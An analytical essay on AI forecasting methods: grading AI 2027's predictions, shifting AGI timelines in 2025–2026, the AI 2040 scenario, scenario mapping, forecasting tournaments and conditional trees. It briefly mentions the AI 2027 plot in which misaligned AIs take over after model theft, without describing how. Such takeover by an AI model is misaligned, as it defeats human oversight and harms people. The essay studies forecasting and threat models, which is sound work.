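
The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defends detailed stories. It argues that many policy proposals turn out to have serious flaws when someone tries to write a plausible story in which they work. Someone who proposes beating China to AGI, for example, has to say what the United States would do with its lead before China catches up.

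Their best example comes from planning a later scenario, in which they wanted the United States and China to agree to pause before either had a superhuman coder. They realised that each side would need technology to check that the other was complying, and that much of it did not exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which became one of their policy priorities. They had a similar problem with *AI 2027*, when they tried to write an ending in which the world slows down for longer than a few months but could not make the international politics believable.

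This is a good reason to write scenarios, but it does not answer Marcus's objection, because *AI 2027* claimed to be predictive and a story can expose a missing step in a plan without being a likely account of the future. The authors also concede much of the psychological objection. They say that writing a scenario can create false confidence, that people may rate an event as more likely because they can easily imagine it, and that relying too much on one story may be the biggest risk.

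### Grading the predictions for 2025

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the story, compared its first months with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates a pace for each quantitative prediction, where 1 means that events moved as fast as the story predicted and 0.5 means half as fast. Overall, progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they revised to about 75% in July after more data came in. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

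- On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the story had scores rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's revenue reached a rate of about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- The story had the leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October.
- Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model that matched the story's dates, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the erroneous graph.

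The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because weighting every prediction equally gives more weight to categories with many predictions. If four predictions about computing power each score 1.0 and one about benchmarks scores 0.4, the average across predictions is 0.88 but the average across categories is 0.70. To their credit, Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer to average by category, even though this makes their story look worse.

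A group grading its own story has plenty of room for judgment, particularly on statements such as "the agents are impressive in theory". The grades cover only the opening months, which stayed close to existing trends, so they don't test the theft by China, the misaligned AIs or the takeover. The pace figure is useful for adjusting the story's dates, but the story can't be given a Brier score because it attaches no probabilities to its events.

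### The forecasts move out and back

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their median forecasts later during 2025, then earlier in 2026. For most of 2026 they focused on the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
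| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the April change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

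By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead were looking for alternatives to time horizons. Their *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admitted that the method had "huge weaknesses", including the old dispute over superexponential growth and doubt about whether any finite time horizon corresponds to full automation. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the gain above normal speed doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would make them 20 times as fast. The gain would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he combined this method with others. The update also estimated that events were now moving at 70% to 90% of the story's pace.

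The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up that came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

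The forecast's return to the year in the title does not confirm the story, because it is still a belief about a year that has not happened yet, held by many of the same people. The same authors' medians in January, which seemed to count against the story, were also forecasts rather than results. The change also relies heavily on one uncertain estimate, and it surprised the forecasters. In August, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% even under their most aggressive model.

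An early date would also support only part of the story. Suppose the rest of the plot has a 1% chance of following if such AI arrives in 2027. Raising the chance of a 2027 arrival from 20% to 60% raises the chance of the whole story from 0.2% to 0.6%. The warning about timing would seem much more credible, but the sequence of theft, leak, vote and takeover would remain very unlikely.

### Whether a race story encourages a race

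Marcus also makes an objection that would matter even if the forecast were good. He thinks stories about imminent superintelligence help companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money, and that a plot about conflict between China and the United States encourages hawks in both countries. A story meant as a warning could then help bring about the race it describes.

The authors say that *AI 2027* is not a recommendation, and both countries lose in the race ending. Kokotajlo told readers on the AI Futures Project's blog that the group's first priority was to be correct and that others would be better at advocacy. These replies do not fully answer the objection, because the race ending only discourages racing if readers believe that the AIs would be misaligned. A reader who thinks the companies can control their systems may notice only that China is a few months behind. US Vice President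 JD Vance has said that he read the scenario, but nobody has measured whether it made governments or investors more or less eager to race.

The group's next scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, is a more direct reply. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) introduced it on 9 July 2026 as an account of what should happen. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Governments make all AI research public so that they can see what others are doing and enforce limits, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. *AI 2040* compares this "Plan A" with four alternatives. In *Plan A*, Thomas Larsen (2026), a co-author of the scenario, says he wants other people to write competing scenarios, some predicting events and others setting out plans.

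*AI 2040* recommends the deal without predicting that governments will adopt it, but it does predict what would follow if they did. Nobody can check these conditional forecasts unless something like the deal takes place. If 2029 passes without one, governments will have rejected the advice in *AI 2040*, but it will not have failed as a forecast.

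## Gruetzemacher's research agenda and ways to join scenarios to probabilities

Before he wrote up the 43 games of Intelligence Rising, Ross Gruetzemacher worked on how to predict progress in AI, and concluded that researchers should combine several methods. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) used a Delphi study to ask other specialists what the field should research. In a Delphi study, experts answer a survey in rounds and see the group's pooled answers before they respond again.

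The organisers invited 32 experts, mostly in economics and forecasting, and 15 took part. In the first round, the experts listed the questions and methods they thought researchers should prioritise. The organisers merged the answers into lists and sent them back for comment. Twelve experts then rated the items from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility.

| Method | Importance | People rating importance | Feasibility |
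|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing statistics and judgment | 4.52 | 6 | 3.78 |
| Extrapolating trends | 4.07 | 6 | 4.40 |
| Scenario analysis | 3.59 | 9 | 4.08 |
| Forecasting tournaments | 2.99 | 8 | 3.93 |
| Simulation and role-play games | 2.91 | 9 | 4.38 |

*Average ratings for five of the 29 methods.*

Experts skipped many items, so each average comes from a handful of people. The gap between mixed methods and role-play is more than three times its standard error, so it is probably not due to chance. The gap between scenario analysis and tournaments is about equal to its standard error, so another dozen experts could easily have reversed the order.

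The ratings are also opinions about research priorities, and nobody has checked them against the accuracy of the methods. The people who came to Green's talks underrated role-play too. The experts seem to have recognised the problem, because they gave their highest importance rating, 4.62, to the question of how to validate forecasts of AI progress. They rated the question of how well long-term forecasting can work at 4.10 for importance but only 2.13 for feasibility, the lowest of any question.

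### From a single story to a map

Gruetzemacher had proposed his own mixed method in 2019, partly in response to a failed 2009 workshop where 13 researchers tried to draw a roadmap to human-level AI. *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (Gruetzemacher and Paradice, 2019) recounts that participants tended to argue for routes that matched their own research and agreed on very little. They produced seven milestones, such as reading comprehension and doing ordinary human jobs, but no route connecting them. The organisers concluded that human-level AI was like a mountain peak with many paths up, and that nobody could tell from below which was easiest.

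Gruetzemacher and Paradice use the term "scenario mapping" for techniques that set no limit on the number of scenarios and connect them in a directed graph, a network whose arrows run from causes to effects. Traditional scenario planning typically produces two to eight scenarios, while one of the mapping techniques produces 30 to 50.

Some invented numbers show what a map adds to a single story. Suppose there is a 60% chance that AI learns to run its own experiments by 2030. If it does, there is a 30% chance that AI automates most AI research by 2032, and if it doesn't, the chance is 10%. The overall chance of automation is

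0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.18 + 0.04 = 22%.

A story in which AI runs its own experiments and then automates research covers only the 18%. The map also includes the other route, and a planner can use it to raise the forecast to 30% if the first step happens or lower it to 10% if 2030 passes without it.

A government might not cut the chance to 10% by banning AI from running experiments, because both developments could result from a third, such as much cheaper computing power, which the ban would leave in place. The arrows in a map therefore need to represent causes, and experts have to judge which ones do.

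Gruetzemacher (2019), in *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, adds dates to the map with a procedure he calls "judgmental distillation mapping":

1. The forecasting team collects historical trends, existing forecasts and scenarios.
2. It shows parts of this material to experts in interviews and questionnaires, and asks how the technologies depend on one another.
3. It condenses the answers into a network of about 6 to 30 technologies.
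4. Forecasters estimate when the nearest technologies will arrive, giving a probability for each possible date. They can use Delphi studies, prediction markets or people with good forecasting records.
5. A computer picks a date for each of these technologies at random, according to the probabilities, and works out when the later ones would follow. Repeating this many times gives a spread of dates for every technology in the network.
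6. The team uses what it has learned to write better questions for the next round, perhaps a year later.

Planners can then write scenarios around the map, adding the politics and economics that it leaves out, and test them in a role-play game.

The experts' judgments in the second step strongly affect the resulting probabilities. Suppose two technologies each have an independent 50% chance of arriving by 2030. If a third technology needs both, the chance that its requirements are in place by then is 25%. If either is enough, the chance is 75%.

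The procedure is expensive, and the team can easily impose its own views when it condenses the interviews. The map in the 2019 paper is only an illustration with randomly chosen dates. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher's 2020 doctoral dissertation, demonstrated two new mapping methods and presented forecasts. The demonstrations show that the methods are workable, but researchers would have to compare their forecasts and those from a simple survey with what happens to find out which predicts better.

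### How forecasters have done on AI

The dates in such a map depend on the forecasts people put into it, and forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. The best evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about threats to humanity and related trends. The participants included subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The outcomes of 38 questions were known by the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* in 2025.

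| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

*Probabilities given in 2022 to results that AI went on to achieve.*

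For the Olympiad question, the superforecasters' forecast of 2.3% gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% gets 0.84, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. All four results depended on rapid progress in language models, so the forecasting errors are closer to one large mistake than to four separate ones. The forecasters were not pessimistic about technology in general, since they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did.

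Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules: assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such rules. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but there was no evidence that the median beat extending the trend. This somewhat supports the Delphi experts' preference for extrapolation, at least over two or three years.

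The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. Respondents predicted the length of the software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the increase that experts expected by December had already happened.

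Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did, so they were no longer the more cautious group on this measure.

A median can also hide a lot of disagreement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, but experts' answers varied widely.

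### Dates that depend on the wording

The spring 2026 survey also covered AGI, defined as an affordable AI system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and 2050 as the median date if that happened. Because that date assumes AGI arrives, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (0.8 × 0.5) rather than 50%.

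Forecasts of a panel's future opinion can also be mistaken for probabilities. LEAP asked experts to predict what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a given written scenario. The average answer for one scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as if it were the scenario's probability, then corrected after readers objected. An expert can be sure that 23% of a divided panel will choose a scenario without believing it has a 23% chance of happening.

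The largest effect of wording appears in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues. A year earlier, the median forecasts were 2060 and 2164.

The 69-year gap is puzzling because the 2023 survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that outperform people at every task, and it is hard to see what job such machines would be unable to do. The RAND report also gives a weaker definition from an older survey: machines that can do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The gap would be less puzzling under that definition, because some jobs would still be left to automate.

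Language models drafted most of the RAND report, and the team says it had to correct invented references and confused concepts. The two definitions were not the only problems that remained. The report also describes LEAP's Millennium Prize question as being about AI solving a problem, when the question also covers AI only helping to solve one. People make such mistakes too, but anyone relying on a figure in the report should check the original survey.

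### Why a good record may not carry over to catastrophes

In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks, so accuracy gave little basis for choosing between forecasts of human extinction. Individual scores on so few questions are noisy, which could hide a modest relationship. After months of structured discussion, experts and superforecasters still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI.

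Forecasters of unprecedented catastrophes have no past cases to count and no feedback to learn from. Those who expect little to change also score well in most years, but their forecasts would be most misleading just before such a catastrophe.

Small probabilities are hard to check even with many cases. Suppose one forecaster gives a type of disaster a 1% chance and another gives it 0.1%. In 100 independent cases, the chance of at least one disaster is 63% if the first forecaster is right and about 10% if the second is. A run of 100 cases without a disaster would therefore be quite likely either way. Nobody will observe 100 separate arrivals of superhuman AI, yet a government might spend ten times as much on prevention if it believed the first forecaster.

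### Short-term questions about long-term scenarios

One response is to ask about nearer events that would show which future is approaching. Philip Tetlock criticised scenario exercises in his books, but by 2020 he supported using scenarios to forecast AI, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out. That year he and J. Peter Scoblic, a researcher in national security, proposed that planners write several contrasting scenarios and a set of short-term questions for each. Forecasters answer the questions, and planners track which scenario the answers support.

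For example, suppose planners give a 30% chance to a future in which the United States and China agree to limit AI and 70% to one in which they race. They ask whether the two governments will open formal talks within a year. Talks are 80% likely if an agreement is coming and 20% likely if it is not. If talks open, the chance of the agreement scenario rises to

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 63%.

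If talks don't open, the probability falls from 30% to about 10%. Even an interesting question would leave the 30% unchanged if its answer were equally likely in both futures. Planners also have to avoid counting the same evidence twice. For example, once talks have opened, a joint press conference about them adds very little new evidence.

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) propose a related method for finding early warning signs of transformative progress in AI. They ask experts to draw the causal links between milestones, so that governments can watch the milestones that many later developments depend on.

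The Forecasting Research Institute builds "conditional trees" by working backwards from a distant outcome, such as a catastrophe caused by AI before 2100. Experts suggest earlier events that would change their minds about how likely the outcome is. Forecasters estimate how likely each event is, and how likely the outcome would be if the event does or doesn't happen. The most informative event becomes the first fork in the tree, and the process repeats along each branch.

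An informative question needs an uncertain answer that would change the forecast considerably. In the earlier example, where the outcome had a 22% chance, the forecast's expected Brier score is 0.172. Learning whether the first step has happened improves it to 0.162. Asking about a dramatic event that would raise the chance of the outcome to 90%, but is itself only 1% likely, would improve the expected score only to 0.167. That is about half the improvement, because the answer will almost certainly be no.

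Trees can also show where people disagree. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot in which 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how society would change, under several hypothetical scenarios. Tracking automation should bring two people's views closer together if they agree about what would follow from automated AI research but disagree about when it will arrive, but it won't if they disagree about the consequences.

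Both methods require many forecasts, which AI may make cheaper. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, 17 AI entries rank above superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard of ForecastBench, a test of forecasting ability. But this is stronger evidence of skill on short-term questions than on long-term ones.

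Question sets and trees improve the part of a forecast that people can check against events. In 2030, forecasters can score the 60% they gave to the first step, but not yet the 30% chance they gave to a catastrophe following it by 2100. If the first step never happens, they can never score the second forecast. An expert with a mistaken theory of how AI causes disasters could predict every milestone correctly and still misjudge the risk of catastrophe.

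### Preparing for one catastrophe or for many

Since the long-term probabilities are so uncertain, Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, without relying on a single date. They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan or an attack like 9/11, which governments plan for in detail even if they think it unlikely. They recommend that a strategy be flexible (able to pursue different goals as circumstances change), adaptive (able to respond to developments that nobody anticipated), and robust (able to withstand shocks). They consider flexibility and adaptiveness especially important because AI may advance faster than expected.

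They also want governments to decide in advance which developments would make them revise their plans, such as AI completing software projects that take people several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. And they want forecasters to ask how the future would change under different policies. A minister can't tell from a 20% chance of disaster whether a particular law would reduce that chance.

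The Centre for Future Generations takes a similar approach. It uses expert groups to develop AI scenarios that highlight important decisions, and it describes the scenarios as "not predictive".

The obvious objection is that a government with a limited budget cannot prepare thoroughly for everything that might happen, and choosing what to prepare for involves judging what is likely. Sarma and colleagues tell planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and demanding, but calling a scenario plausible is itself a rough judgment of probability.

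The advice still holds, because planners can often choose well without a precise probability. Suppose exactly one of several disasters will happen, and a government can afford one programme. A specialised defence would prevent 80 units of damage, but only if the disaster is the theft of a powerful AI model. A general programme of emergency teams and backup systems would prevent 20 units whichever disaster happens. The specialised defence is better only if the chance of theft is above 25%, since 0.25 × 80 = 20. If forecasters' estimates run from 2% to 10%, the government should choose the general programme, whichever forecaster is right. If they run from 10% to 50%, better forecasts could change the decision and are worth paying for.

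General preparation is most attractive when many disasters call for the same response. Sarma and colleagues say that planning for difficult scenarios often produces tools useful in easier ones. That is reasonable for emergency teams, but some scenarios call for opposite policies. The theft in *AI 2027* is an argument for keeping AI research secret, while the agreement in *AI 2040* depends on making it public. A government can delay that choice or keep some of its options open, but it cannot make published research secret again, so it has to judge which danger is more likely.
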